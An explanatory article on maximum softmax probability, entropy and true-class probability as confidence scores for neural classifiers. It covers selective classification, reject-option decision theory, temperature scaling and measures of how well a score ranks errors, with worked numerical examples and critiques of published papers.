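# Maximum softmax probability as an uncertainty measure for neural classifiers, compared with entropy and true-class probability

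## What maximum softmax probability, entropy and true-class probability measure

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest class probability that a neural network assigns to an input. Engineers use it to decide how far to trust a prediction. For example, they might accept a photograph labeled "cat" with probability 0.99 but review one labeled "cat" with probability 0.45. Entropy measures how widely the same probabilities are spread over the classes, and true-class probability (TCP) is the probability assigned to the correct class. A confidence score is any number attached to a prediction that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. MSP and TCP are confidence scores, and entropy becomes one when its sign is reversed.

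### One output, three measures

A neural classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The results are positive and add to 1, and the class with the largest is the prediction.

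A network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses might give one photograph the logits (2, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The prediction is "cat" and the MSP is 0.665. Only the differences between the logits affect the probabilities, so (12, 11, 10) would give the same result.

Training adjusts the network's weights to maximise the probability of the labelled class across the training examples. This pushes the output towards the posterior, the true probability of each class given the input. If the output equalled the posterior, 665 of every 1,000 photographs like this one would show cats. One minus the MSP would then be the exact chance of an error, and rejecting the inputs with the lowest MSP would be the best policy. Real networks only approximate the posterior, and they are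 often overconfident.

Entropy is minus the sum of p log p over the classes. For the example, that is 0.271 + 0.344 + 0.217, or 0.83 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log 3 or about 1.10, when the three classes are equally probable. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) names MSP and entropy as the two common ways to get an uncertainty estimate from a softmax. MSP rises with confidence while entropy falls, so one of them needs a minus sign before any comparison.

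With two classes, MSP and entropy rank predictions identically, because entropy falls whenever MSP rises. With three or more, entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) have the same MSP, but their entropies are 0.67 and 0.95 nats. This extra information may not help to find errors, because if the probabilities are accurate, both predictions have a 40% chance of being wrong.

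Two related measures also appear often. The Gini score is the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.51 in the example, and is higher when the probability is more concentrated. The margin is the difference between the top two class probabilities, here 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.42. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) lists the margin with MSP and negative entropy among the common confidence scores.

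TCP depends on the true label as well as the network's output. In the photograph example, TCP is 0.665 if the animal is a cat, 0.245 if it is a dog and 0.090 if it is a horse, while MSP is the same in all three cases. TCP equals MSP when the prediction is right and is lower when the prediction is wrong (ties aside). Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed TCP as the better target for a confidence score in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*. Computing TCP requires the label, and anyone who has the label already knows whether the prediction is right. A system in use can only estimate TCP, and Corbière and colleagues train a second network to do this.

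### Accepting, abstaining and handing over

Operators usually set a threshold on MSP and accept only the predictions that reach it. The cat prediction in the example passes a threshold of 0.6 but not one of 0.7. Below the threshold, the system can abstain or pass the input to a person or to a slower, better system. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification, and the MSP version is also called softmax response, as in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes it from giving a model an explicit "I don't know" option, because the model learns that option from its training targets, whereas the operator sets a threshold after training and can pick any value.

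N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, apply the rule to diatoms, microscopic algae that biologists identify to judge the state of rivers and lakes. Their network sorts microscope images into 759 classes and classifies 95% of the test images correctly. With an MSP threshold of 0.934, it accepts its own prediction for 66.2% of the images and defers the other 33.8% to a taxonomist. The macro-F1 score, an accuracy measure that gives every species equal weight, is 90.35% on all images and 99.01% on the accepted ones. Of the 7,090 test images, the network misclassifies roughly 355 and defers roughly 2,400, so even if all the misclassified images are deferred, more than four in five of the deferred images were classified correctly.

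Choi, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Driven Classification of Application Types*, found thresholding MSP less effective. They classify internet traffic flows by application, such as video, e-mail or gaming, with an extra class for background traffic such as advertisements and trackers. Raising the MSP threshold to 0.95 increased the macro-F1 of their better network from 0.87 to 0.93, but only 69% of the application traffic was then both accepted and correctly labelled. Many errors also had a high MSP, so a threshold of 0.9 still accepted about 40% of that network's errors and about 60% of the other network's.

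The United States Bureau of Labor Statistics turns written descriptions of workplace injuries into standard codes, and since survey year 2014 it has let a model assign a code whenever the model's confidence exceeds a preset threshold. The Bureau reported in January 2024 that the model's share had grown from 26% of occupation codes in 2014 to about 92% of all codes for 2021–22. It does not specify which confidence score it uses, but the models it names, multinomial logistic regression and later deep networks, normally end in a softmax. In slides from 2019, Bureau staff explained that the threshold can be chosen by trying each value from 0 to 100%, using the model's code above it and the human's code below it, and comparing the results with codes settled by a panel of experts. This method requires labelled examples and a score that ranks errors near the bottom, but the score need not be an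 accurate probability.

Entropy can also be used to discard uncertain predictions. *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people and discards predictions whose entropy exceeds 0.9, on a scale where 1 is an even split. This kept 88% of 882 validation cases and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. With two classes, the rule is equivalent to discarding predictions with an MSP below about 0.68.

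### Three tasks that look alike

Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, aims to separate a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones, and depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration depends on their values, because it is the agreement between stated probability and observed frequency. For example, a calibrated classifier's predictions made at 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to recognise inputs from a different source than the training data, often from a class the network was not trained on.

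*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which established MSP as the standard baseline, treated error detection and OOD detection as two related problems. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers have since conflated several such tasks, by saying they want to detect a classifier's failures and then testing whether a score can distinguish one dataset from another. For the pet classifier, a photograph of a truck is OOD, and any answer the network gives is wrong. A blurred photograph of an ordinary cat that the network classifies as a dog is also an error, but the input is of a familiar kind, so the usual OOD test rewards a score for not flagging it. A cartoon cat may be unlike anything in the training set and still be classified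 correctly. A change to the score can therefore improve error detection while making OOD detection worse, or the reverse.

MSP can also rank predictions well without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Suppose a network makes six predictions. Those with MSP 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 are right, and those with 0.95 and 0.94 are wrong. The ranking is perfect, since a threshold of 0.955 removes both errors and nothing else, but the calibration is poor, since the average MSP is 0.965 and the accuracy is 0.667. If all six predictions instead have an MSP of 0.667 and four are right, the calibration is as good as it can be, but MSP can't help find the errors, because every threshold accepts all six predictions or none.

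Calibration is usually measured by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by MSP, takes the gap between average MSP and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With 15 equal bins, as in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the first set of six falls entirely into the top bin and has an ECE of 0.298. The second set has an ECE of zero.

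The same split occurs with real data. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two small networks to tell normal from abnormal cervical cells, then averaged their probabilities. The averaged model's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the better single network, but it ranked errors much better. Accepting only its most confident predictions covered 72.8% of the cells without a mistake, compared with 18.3% for the single network. Its ECE, however, was higher, at 0.0339 compared with 0.0247. The dataset has only 917 images, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the better ranking held in all five cross-validation folds. The averaged model also missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. Ranking and calibration measures would not reveal this difference because they treat all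 errors alike.

Temperature scaling, the standard fix for poor calibration, divides all logits by one constant before the softmax. N'gadi and colleagues fitted a constant of 2.12 to their diatom network, which reduced its ECE from 0.117 to 0.055. Calibration lets a biologist read a score of 0.934 as something close to a probability. It isn't necessary for setting a threshold, which can be done by counting errors on labelled data, although N'gadi and colleagues hold that a trustworthy threshold needs calibrated scores.

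With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the ranking of inputs by MSP, although Corbière and colleagues write that it leaves the ranking of confidence scores unchanged. Albzour and Lam write the same, which is true for their two-class problem. For example, an input with logits (1, 0, −9) has an MSP of 0.731, and another with logits (1.8, 0, 0) has an MSP of 0.752. Dividing all the logits by 2 changes these values to 0.620 and 0.552, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted class, but it may change which inputs are rejected.

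### Measuring a ranking

A threshold splits the inputs into accepted and rejected. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Lowering the threshold to accept one more input at a time traces the risk-coverage curve.

We can draw such a curve for six new photographs, four of which the network classifies correctly. MSP ranks the predictions, from most to least confident, in the order right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong. A second confidence score ranks them in the order right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right.

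| Accepted | Coverage | Added by MSP | Risk with MSP | Added by second score | Risk with second score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | right | 0 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | wrong | 0.500 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 50% | right | 0.333 | right | 0 |
| 4 | 67% | right | 0.250 | wrong | 0.250 |
| 5 | 83% | right | 0.200 | wrong | 0.400 |
| 6 | 100% | wrong | 0.333 | right | 0.333 |

Both curves end at 0.333, the network's overall error rate, because the order no longer matters at full coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the six risks, and lower is better. MSP has an AURC of 1.617 / 6 = 0.269, and the second score has 0.983 / 6 = 0.164. A perfect order, with both errors last, would give 0.089, and a random order would give 0.333 on average. Some researchers subtract the perfect order's AURC and report the excess (E-AURC), which is 0.181 for MSP and 0.075 for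 the second score.

AURC penalizes confident mistakes heavily because an error near the top of the confidence ranking stays in the accepted group at every later step. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) includes a form of the sum that shows the weights explicitly. With six predictions, an error in first place has a weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45, nearly fifteen times the weight of an error in last place, which is 1/6. AUGRC, a variant that penalizes confident mistakes less heavily, divides the accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. Under AUGRC, the two scores are much closer, at 0.167 and 0.139. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers AUGRC but keeps E-AURC because it focuses on low coverage, where AUGRC has less weight.

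The right denominator for the error rate depends on who the errors affect. In *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026), a small classifier predicts what a user wants, and the system serves a stored answer if the confidence is high enough and otherwise calls a language model. Such a system should limit the share of all queries that get a wrong stored answer. A doctor who reads only the accepted results would care more about the error rate among those.

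Small differences in calculation also mean that AURC values from different papers are not always exactly comparable. *ShiftGuard* averages over random orders when scores tie, while Albzour and Lam compute the area with trapezoids and stretch it to cover the full range.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random correct prediction scores higher than a random wrong one. Four correct and two wrong predictions make eight pairs. MSP ranks five of them correctly and the second score ranks six, giving AUROCs of 0.625 and 0.75, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. In OOD detection, AUROC is instead the chance that a familiar input ranks above an unfamiliar one. AUROC doesn't measure how many errors the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues object to using it to compare methods that alter the classifier itself, because a method can raise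 AUROC by adding easily detected errors while making the system worse. They recommend AURC, which reflects both accuracy and ranking.

The false positive rate at 95% true positives is a single point on the curve. It is the share of errors accepted when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the correct predictions. With only four correct predictions, the threshold must accept all four. At that point MSP also accepts one of the two errors, a rate of 50%, and the second score accepts both, a rate of 100%.

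The last measure, the precision-recall area with errors as positives (AUPR-error), is computed by flagging predictions as errors, starting with the least confident. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors, and recall is the share of all errors flagged so far. MSP's least confident prediction is an error, so precision there is 1. The second error is fifth from the bottom, where precision is 2/5. Averaging the precision at each error, a common way to compute the area, gives 0.70. The second score ranks the errors second and third from the bottom, with precisions of 1/2 and 2/3, which average 0.58. An uninformative score would get roughly the error rate, here 0.33. Because this baseline depends on the classifier's accuracy, AUPR-error values from classifiers of different accuracy are not directly comparable.

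| Measure | MSP | Second score | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.269 | 0.164 | second score |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.625 | 0.750 | second score |
| False positive rate at 95% true positives (lower is better) | 50% | 100% | MSP |
| AUPR-error (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.58 | MSP |

AURC and AUPR-error favor different scores here because each score ranks a different prediction badly. MSP gives very high confidence to one wrong prediction, which weighs heavily in AURC. The second score gives its lowest confidence to a correct prediction, which lowers AUPR-error because that prediction is the first to be flagged as an error. Corbière and colleagues judge confidence scores mainly by AUPR-error and Jaeger and colleagues by AURC, so the two groups could prefer different scores on the same predictions.

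## Maximum softmax probability against entropy in decision theory

Performance measures such as AURC compare scores on one set of predictions. Decision theory lets us derive the best score in advance, given a loss function and the assumption that the softmax output equals the posterior. MSP is best when all errors are equally bad, and entropy is best under log loss.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow introduced the option to reject an input in 1957, for machines that read characters, and returned to it in 1970. Suppose that an error has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and abstaining has a loss of c. If the posterior probabilities for an input are p₁ to p_K, answering with class i has an expected loss of 1 − p_i. The most probable class therefore has the lowest expected loss, which is 1 − MSP. Answering is worthwhile when this loss is no more than c, so Chow's rule is to accept the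 prediction when MSP is at least 1 − c and otherwise abstain.

Answering on the cat photograph, which has an MSP of 0.665, has an expected loss of 0.335, so the classifier should answer if the loss for abstaining is 0.4 and abstain if it is 0.3. Because MSP is never below 1/K for K classes, a three-class classifier should always answer if the loss for abstaining is more than 2/3. The diatom network's threshold of 0.934 is right if the loss for sending an image to a taxonomist is 0.066, about a fifteenth of the loss for an error.

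Few operators can assign a loss to abstaining, especially when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as patients harmed and hours of a doctor's time. They may prefer to fix the coverage and minimise the error rate, or to fix the error rate and maximise the coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the best strategy for both problems, as for the problem with a set loss for abstaining, is to accept the inputs with the lowest expected loss.

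Suppose a system accepts an input with a 30% chance of error and rejects an equally common input with a 10% chance. Accepting the second instead of the first lowers the error rate without changing the coverage. The error rate at a given coverage is therefore lowest when every accepted input has a lower chance of error than every rejected one.

When the target is a fixed error rate, the best policy can accept predictions whose own chance of error is above that rate, because safer predictions bring the average down. Take four equally common groups of inputs with error chances of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and a target error rate of 10%. Accepting the first two groups gives an error rate of 7.5%, and accepting the first three gives 11.7%. The best policy accepts the first two groups and a random half of the third, which gives exactly 10% at a coverage of 62.5%. An operator who wants 90% accuracy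 and rejects everything with an MSP below 0.90 would reach only 50% coverage.

Franc and colleagues allow any loss, and MSP is no longer the right score when some errors carry a larger loss than others. Suppose missing an abnormal cervical cell has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. A cell with a 20% chance of being abnormal has an expected loss of 2 if the system calls it normal and 0.8 if the system calls it abnormal, so "abnormal" is the better answer even though "normal" is four times as probable. A cell with a 50% chance of being abnormal has an expected loss of only 0.5 if called abnormal. The second cell is therefore safer to accept, even though its MSP is lower (0.5 against 0.8).

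Chow's rule also doesn't cover unfamiliar inputs, such as the truck shown to the pet classifier, because no posterior over cats, dogs and horses describes them. In the terms of *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), it is a rule for ambiguity rejection, not novelty rejection.

### A different loss for each measure

Chow's derivation assumes that the system names one class. Suppose instead that it must report a probability q_i for every class, and that a later user incurs a penalty that depends on the whole report.

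Under logarithmic loss, the penalty for reporting the distribution q is −log q_y, where y is the correct class. If the posterior is p, the expected penalty is −Σ p_i log q_i, which is smallest when q equals p. This minimum is −Σ p_i log p_i, the entropy of p.

Under the squared loss, also called the Brier loss, the penalty is the sum over classes of (q_i − y_i)², where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the labels follow p, the expected penalty is Σ (q_i − p_i)² + Σ p_i(1 − p_i). The first sum is zero when q equals p, and the second equals 1 − Σ p_i², or 1 minus the Gini score. This is also the error rate of a classifier that picks its answer at random according to p. The Gini score equals the average true-class probability under p, so it is relevant to predicting true-class probability without the label.

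For the cat photograph, the lowest expected losses are 0.335 for counting errors, 0.83 for the logarithmic loss and 0.49 for the squared loss. The argument for accepting the inputs with the lowest expected loss applies to all three losses. So a system that incurs the logarithmic loss should threshold the entropy, and one that incurs the squared loss should threshold the Gini score.

DOCTOR, a method that Granese and colleagues proposed in 2021, illustrates how close these scores are. One version divides the error rate of the randomised classifier by its success rate and rejects the input if the ratio is too high. The other does the same with 1 − MSP and MSP. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) show that when only the network's output is available, the first version is equivalent to thresholding the Gini score and the second to thresholding MSP. Granese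 and colleagues nevertheless reported different results for the second version and for MSP, which Cattelan and Silva suspect was because they tried too few thresholds.

With two classes, the choice of loss makes no difference to the ranking, because the Gini score rises and entropy falls whenever MSP rises.

With more classes, a single MSP, m, is compatible with a range of entropies. The maximum occurs when the other K − 1 classes share the remaining probability equally:

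highest entropy = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) + (1 − m) log(K − 1)

If m is at least 0.5, the minimum occurs when one other class has all the remaining probability, which removes the last term. If m is below 0.5, no other class can have all the remaining probability, because that would exceed m. The minimum then occurs when as many classes as possible have probability m and one more has whatever is left.

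| MSP | Lowest entropy | Highest, 3 classes | Highest, 10 classes | Highest, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.04 | 1.79 | 4.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.55 | 3.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

With 1,000 classes, as in the common ImageNet benchmark, a prediction with an MSP of 0.90 can have an entropy of 1.02, while one with an MSP of 0.50 can have an entropy of 0.69. Entropy would then rank a prediction with a 10% chance of error as less certain than one with a 50% chance. The Gini score can't produce so large a ranking error, because for any number of classes, 1 minus the score lies between 0.18 and 0.19 at an MSP of 0.90 and between 0.50 and 0.75 at an MSP of 0.50. Small probabilities add almost nothing to the Gini score because they are squared, but the logarithm gives them considerable weight in entropy.

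### Two outputs that MSP and entropy rank differently

Maximum softmax probability and entropy can disagree about which of two outputs is more uncertain, even with only four classes. Let output A be (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01) and output B be (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15). A splits almost all the probability between two classes, while B gives just over half to one class and divides the rest equally among the other three.

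| Loss | Lowest expected loss | A | B | Safer output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting errors | 1 − MSP | 0.50 | 0.45 | B |
| Logarithmic | entropy | 0.79 | 1.18 | A |
| Squared | 1 − Gini score | 0.52 | 0.63 | A |

If the probabilities are accurate, 1,000 inputs like A lead to 500 errors and 1,000 like B lead to 450. If an abstention counts as 0.47 of an error, the classifier should answer B and abstain on A. No entropy threshold can produce that policy, because entropy ranks the pair in the wrong order for finding errors, so any threshold that accepts B also accepts A.

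Entropy is the right score when the loss depends on how much uncertainty remains after the network's prediction. Suppose a biologist identifies a rejected specimen with yes-or-no tests that each check for one species, starting with the most probable. She needs 1.52 tests on average for A and 1.75 for B, so A takes less work, although the network's answer is wrong more often for A. Entropy, converted to bits, is a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no tests under any testing strategy, and is 1.14 for A and 1.71 for B. A shortlist of two species would contain the right one 98% of the time for A and 70% of the time for B.

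The same reasoning applies when another program uses all the probabilities, for instance to combine them with a second sensor's evidence, and when a researcher is choosing which examples would be most informative to label. Entropy is a natural score for that choice because it is the average surprise, −log p_y, at learning the true class. However, a high value may also come from an image that nobody could label reliably.

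Corbière and colleagues also criticize entropy as an error detector because an overconfident network can produce the same sharp peak for a wrong prediction as for a right one. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to MSP, which would be high in both cases. The objection that A and B illustrate is specific to entropy and holds even for a perfectly accurate network.

### How temperature changes the ranking

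Temperature scaling can reverse the order of A and B. Dividing the logits by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add to 1. MSP then becomes

MSP at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σ r_j^(1/T))

where r_j is the original probability of class j divided by that of the predicted class, and the sum runs over the other classes. For A the ratios are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, which add to 1.00 and give an MSP of 0.50. For B there are three ratios of 0.273, which add to 0.818 and give 0.55. At a temperature of 2, each ratio becomes its square root. The sums are then 1.263 and 1.567, and MSP is 0.442 for A and 0.390 for B. The order changes at a temperature of about 1.24, well below the 2.12 that N'gadi and colleagues fitted to their diatom network.

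MSP depends only on the sum of the other classes' probabilities, each divided by the top class's probability. With two classes, the sum has one term, so the input with the smaller ratio has the higher MSP at every temperature. With three or more, raising the temperature increases small ratios proportionally more than large ones, which particularly lowers the MSP of an output with several moderate rivals.

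Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes for a single input, but with more than two classes it can change the order of inputs by maximum softmax probability (MSP). Corbière and colleagues claimed that this ranking of inputs stays the same, and *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) repeats the claim, although most of their experiments used ten or more classes.

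Others have noticed the distinction. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) is about sets of labels that contain the true one with a guaranteed probability. The method keeps every label whose probability exceeds a common threshold, so reordering probabilities across inputs changes which sets are possible. In the experiments, calibrated probabilities gave smaller sets. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) concerns networks that can stop at an intermediate layer when the prediction there is confident enough. It gives an example with three images and four classes in which three temperatures produce three different orders:

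| Temperature | MSP, first image | MSP, second image | MSP, third image | Order, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.594 | 0.771 | 0.575 | second, first, third |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.400 | 0.380 | first, second, third |
| 3 | 0.328 | 0.296 | 0.299 | first, third, second |

The extremes of temperature explain the pattern. At a very low temperature, the largest ratio dominates the sum, and Cattelan and Silva show that MSP then ranks inputs almost exactly by the difference between the top two logits. At a very high temperature, MSP is approximately (1/K)(1 + (z_max − z_mean)/T), so it ranks inputs by how far the top logit is above the average logit. The second image has three rival classes, each with half the top probability. It ranks first at low temperature because the difference between its top two logits is large, and last at high temperature because the difference between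 its top logit and the average is small.

It is less clear how often such swaps occur. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) give their own three-class example but argue that swaps affect only a vanishingly small subset of inputs, because the curves for two inputs cross, if at all, at isolated temperatures and only for finely tuned logits. But two inputs swap whenever their curves cross an odd number of times between 1 and the fitted temperature, even if the fitted temperature is not itself a crossing. The curves for A and B cross once, at about 1.24, so every temperature above that reverses their order, and small changes to their probabilities wouldn't prevent it. Theory alone can't determine how many pairs in a real dataset behave this way, and surveys of pretrained classifiers have measured gains from tuning the temperature.

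A reversal can correct the ranking or make it wrong. If the original softmax output equals the posterior, B is the safer prediction, and a temperature of 2 makes the ranking wrong. If the output at a temperature of 2 equals the posterior instead, A is safer, and the original ranking was wrong.

### The gap between a real classifier and a perfect one

Rabanser and Papernot analyse why real selective classifiers fall short of perfect ones. They compare them with a perfect ordering, which ranks every correct prediction ahead of every error. For a classifier with overall accuracy a, this ordering gives 100% accuracy at any coverage up to a, and an accuracy of a/c at any higher coverage c. The gap at a given coverage is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy, and the average gap over all coverages is the E-AURC.

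When two of the six photographs ranked by MSP in the earlier risk-coverage table are accepted, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 50%, a gap of 0.5. The gap is 0.333 with three accepted, 0.25 with four, and zero with one, five or six. The six gaps average 0.181, which is the E-AURC calculated before.

Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap by the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the chance that even the best possible classifier errs on the accepted inputs, because the input doesn't determine the label.
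- Approximation error is the additional chance of error because the network is not the best possible classifier.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted inputs with an equal number chosen by their true chance of being classified correctly.
- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a finite test set and shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples.
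- The last term collects practical problems, mainly imperfect training and data that differ from the training data.

They describe the sum as an error budget, but the terms don't add up to the gap. Suppose the best possible classifier for a two-class problem is right 90% of the time on half the inputs and 70% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so the perfect ordering would have 100% accuracy at 50% coverage. Accepting exactly the easier half gives 90%. If MSP accepts some of the harder inputs instead and reaches 85%, the gap is 15 points, but the bound attributes 15 points to Bayes noise and another 5 to ranking error, for a total of 20.

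The gap from the perfect ordering splits exactly into only two parts. In this example, the best available ranking falls 10 points short of the perfect ordering, and ranking error adds another 5 points. No confidence score based on the input can remove the first part, because it exists whenever some predictions are neither certainly right nor certainly wrong.

The formula for approximation error also mistakenly compares the classifier's chance of being right with the probability of class 1, instead of with the best achievable chance of being right. If class 1 has a probability of 10% for every input and the classifier always answers 1, the formula gives an approximation error of zero, ranking error is zero, and Bayes noise is 0.1. But at 10% coverage, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 100% and the classifier has 10%, a gap of 0.9 that exceeds the bound. The intended definition fixes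 this, and the five causes are still a useful list.

Rabanser and Papernot vary the causes one at a time, as far as possible. To study approximation error, they fit models of increasing flexibility to "two moons", a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. They also train a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). In each case, the more capable models come closer to the perfect ordering. To study Bayes noise, they blur the two crescents into each other and test on the CIFAR images whose labels human annotators disagreed about most, and they find that more noise produces a larger gap.

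To test calibration, Rabanser and Papernot compare four scores on the same three architectures. The first two are plain MSP and MSP after temperature scaling. The third comes from self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training, and the fourth comes from an ensemble of five independently trained networks. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap slightly, and the ensemble reduced it most. Rabanser and Papernot describe temperature scaling here as monotone, meaning that it preserves order, which contradicts their own three-class example. The contradiction doesn't affect their finding that temperature scaling made little difference to the gap on these networks.

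The gap between the classifiers and the perfect ordering also widened when the test data changed, and stronger changes widened it further. The changes were shearing, rotating and shifting the two crescents; applying noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to CIFAR-10 images; and testing a tumour detector on tissue from a different hospital.

A smaller experiment tests Google's Gemma 3 language model at 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, taking MSP from the first token of the answer. Moving from the smaller model to the larger raises accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.6% to 74.5% and lowers E-AURC from 0.107 to 0.082. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy rises from 56.2% to 68.9% and E-AURC falls from 0.114 to 0.091. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap.

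The larger model doesn't rank its errors any better relative to chance. A more accurate classifier has a smaller E-AURC even with a random ranking, so Cattelan and Silva divide by the random ranking's value, which is −a log a for a classifier with accuracy a. After this correction, the smaller model scores 0.35 and the larger one 0.37 on MMLU, and both score 0.35 on ARC-Challenge.

The smaller model's E-AURC is 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking can have an E-AURC of at most 0.368, so on the noisiest questions MSP was at best slightly better than chance. MSP may be a poor guide to which answers are wrong, or the answers may all have been about equally likely to be wrong.

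### MSP when the softmax output is not the posterior

Chow's rule requires the softmax output to equal the posterior, but MSP can rank predictions optimally without this. Franc and colleagues show that for any fixed classifier, the optimal policy accepts the predictions with the lowest true expected loss. When all errors cost the same, these are the predictions with the highest true chance of being right. MSP ranks them correctly whenever it increases with that chance, even if its values are far too high. In that case, an overconfident network may need a threshold other than 1 − c, but it can still use MSP as its score.

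Recalibrating MSP with an increasing function can't improve the ranking, because each prediction keeps its place. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning because it replaces all the scores within an interval with one value, which creates ties and discards the order inside each interval.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking either, and sometimes no score computed from the softmax output would rank the predictions better. Suppose the pet classifier outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for 1,000 sharp photographs and 1,000 blurred ones, and is right on 98% of the sharp ones and 82% of the blurred ones. The classifier is perfectly calibrated at 0.90, but sharp and blurred photographs have the same MSP, entropy and Gini score, and changing the softmax temperature doesn't separate them. A score can rank the sharp photographs first only if it uses information from outside the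 softmax output, such as the network's internal features or the disagreement among several networks.

Rabanser and Papernot looked for such information directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the remaining 20% to train a small second network to predict, from the ResNet's internal features, whether the ResNet's answer is wrong. They compared the squared error of this prediction with that of 1 − MSP. On CIFAR-10, the second network's advantage hardly grew as the ResNet trained. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, its advantage over both plain and temperature-scaled MSP grew considerably. The ensemble showed no such growth on any of the three datasets.

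A large advantage can come entirely from poor calibration, so they are wrong to interpret it as proof of a poor ranking. In the earlier set of six predictions, the four right ones had MSPs from 0.96 to 0.99 and the two wrong ones had 0.95 and 0.94, so the ranking by MSP was already perfect. A second network that learned to answer "wrong" below 0.955 would still have a squared error of zero, compared with about 0.30 for 1 − MSP. The result for temperature-scaled MSP is stronger evidence of a poor ranking, because the advantage still grew after scaling had removed much of the calibration error. It suggests that on the harder datasets the internal features contain information about errors that MSP does not capture. However, the published comparison gives only the change in the advantage since the first pass through the training data, so the full size of the advantage is unknown.

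Sometimes the softmax output does contain the necessary information, but MSP is a poor summary of it. Cattelan and Silva describe a network that spreads too much probability over classes it has effectively ruled out. With 1,000 classes, it might give 0.50 to the predicted class and about 0.0005 to each of the others. Output A also has an MSP of 0.50, but its second class has 0.48. If the spread over the other 999 classes is an artefact of training, the first prediction is much more likely to be right than A, but MSP ranks them equally. Entropy does worse, because it ranks the first prediction as far more uncertain than A (4.15 nats against 0.79). The difference between the top two logits ranks them correctly, and so does MSP at a low temperature.

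This is one way in which entropy can be less reliable than MSP for finding errors when there are many classes. But entropy could rank errors better than MSP if the probabilities of a network's second and third choices carry information about its mistakes that the top probability lacks. Chow's rule excludes this only for a network whose softmax output equals the posterior.

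## True-class probability: its guarantees and what can be predicted without the label

True-class probability (TCP) separates correct predictions from incorrect ones far better than MSP, but only because it uses the label. Without labels, TCP is useful only to the extent that a second model can predict it from the input.

### Two guarantees

For a classifier with K classes, Corbière and colleagues state two guarantees:

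- If TCP is above 1/2, the prediction is correct.
- If TCP is below 1/K, the prediction is wrong.

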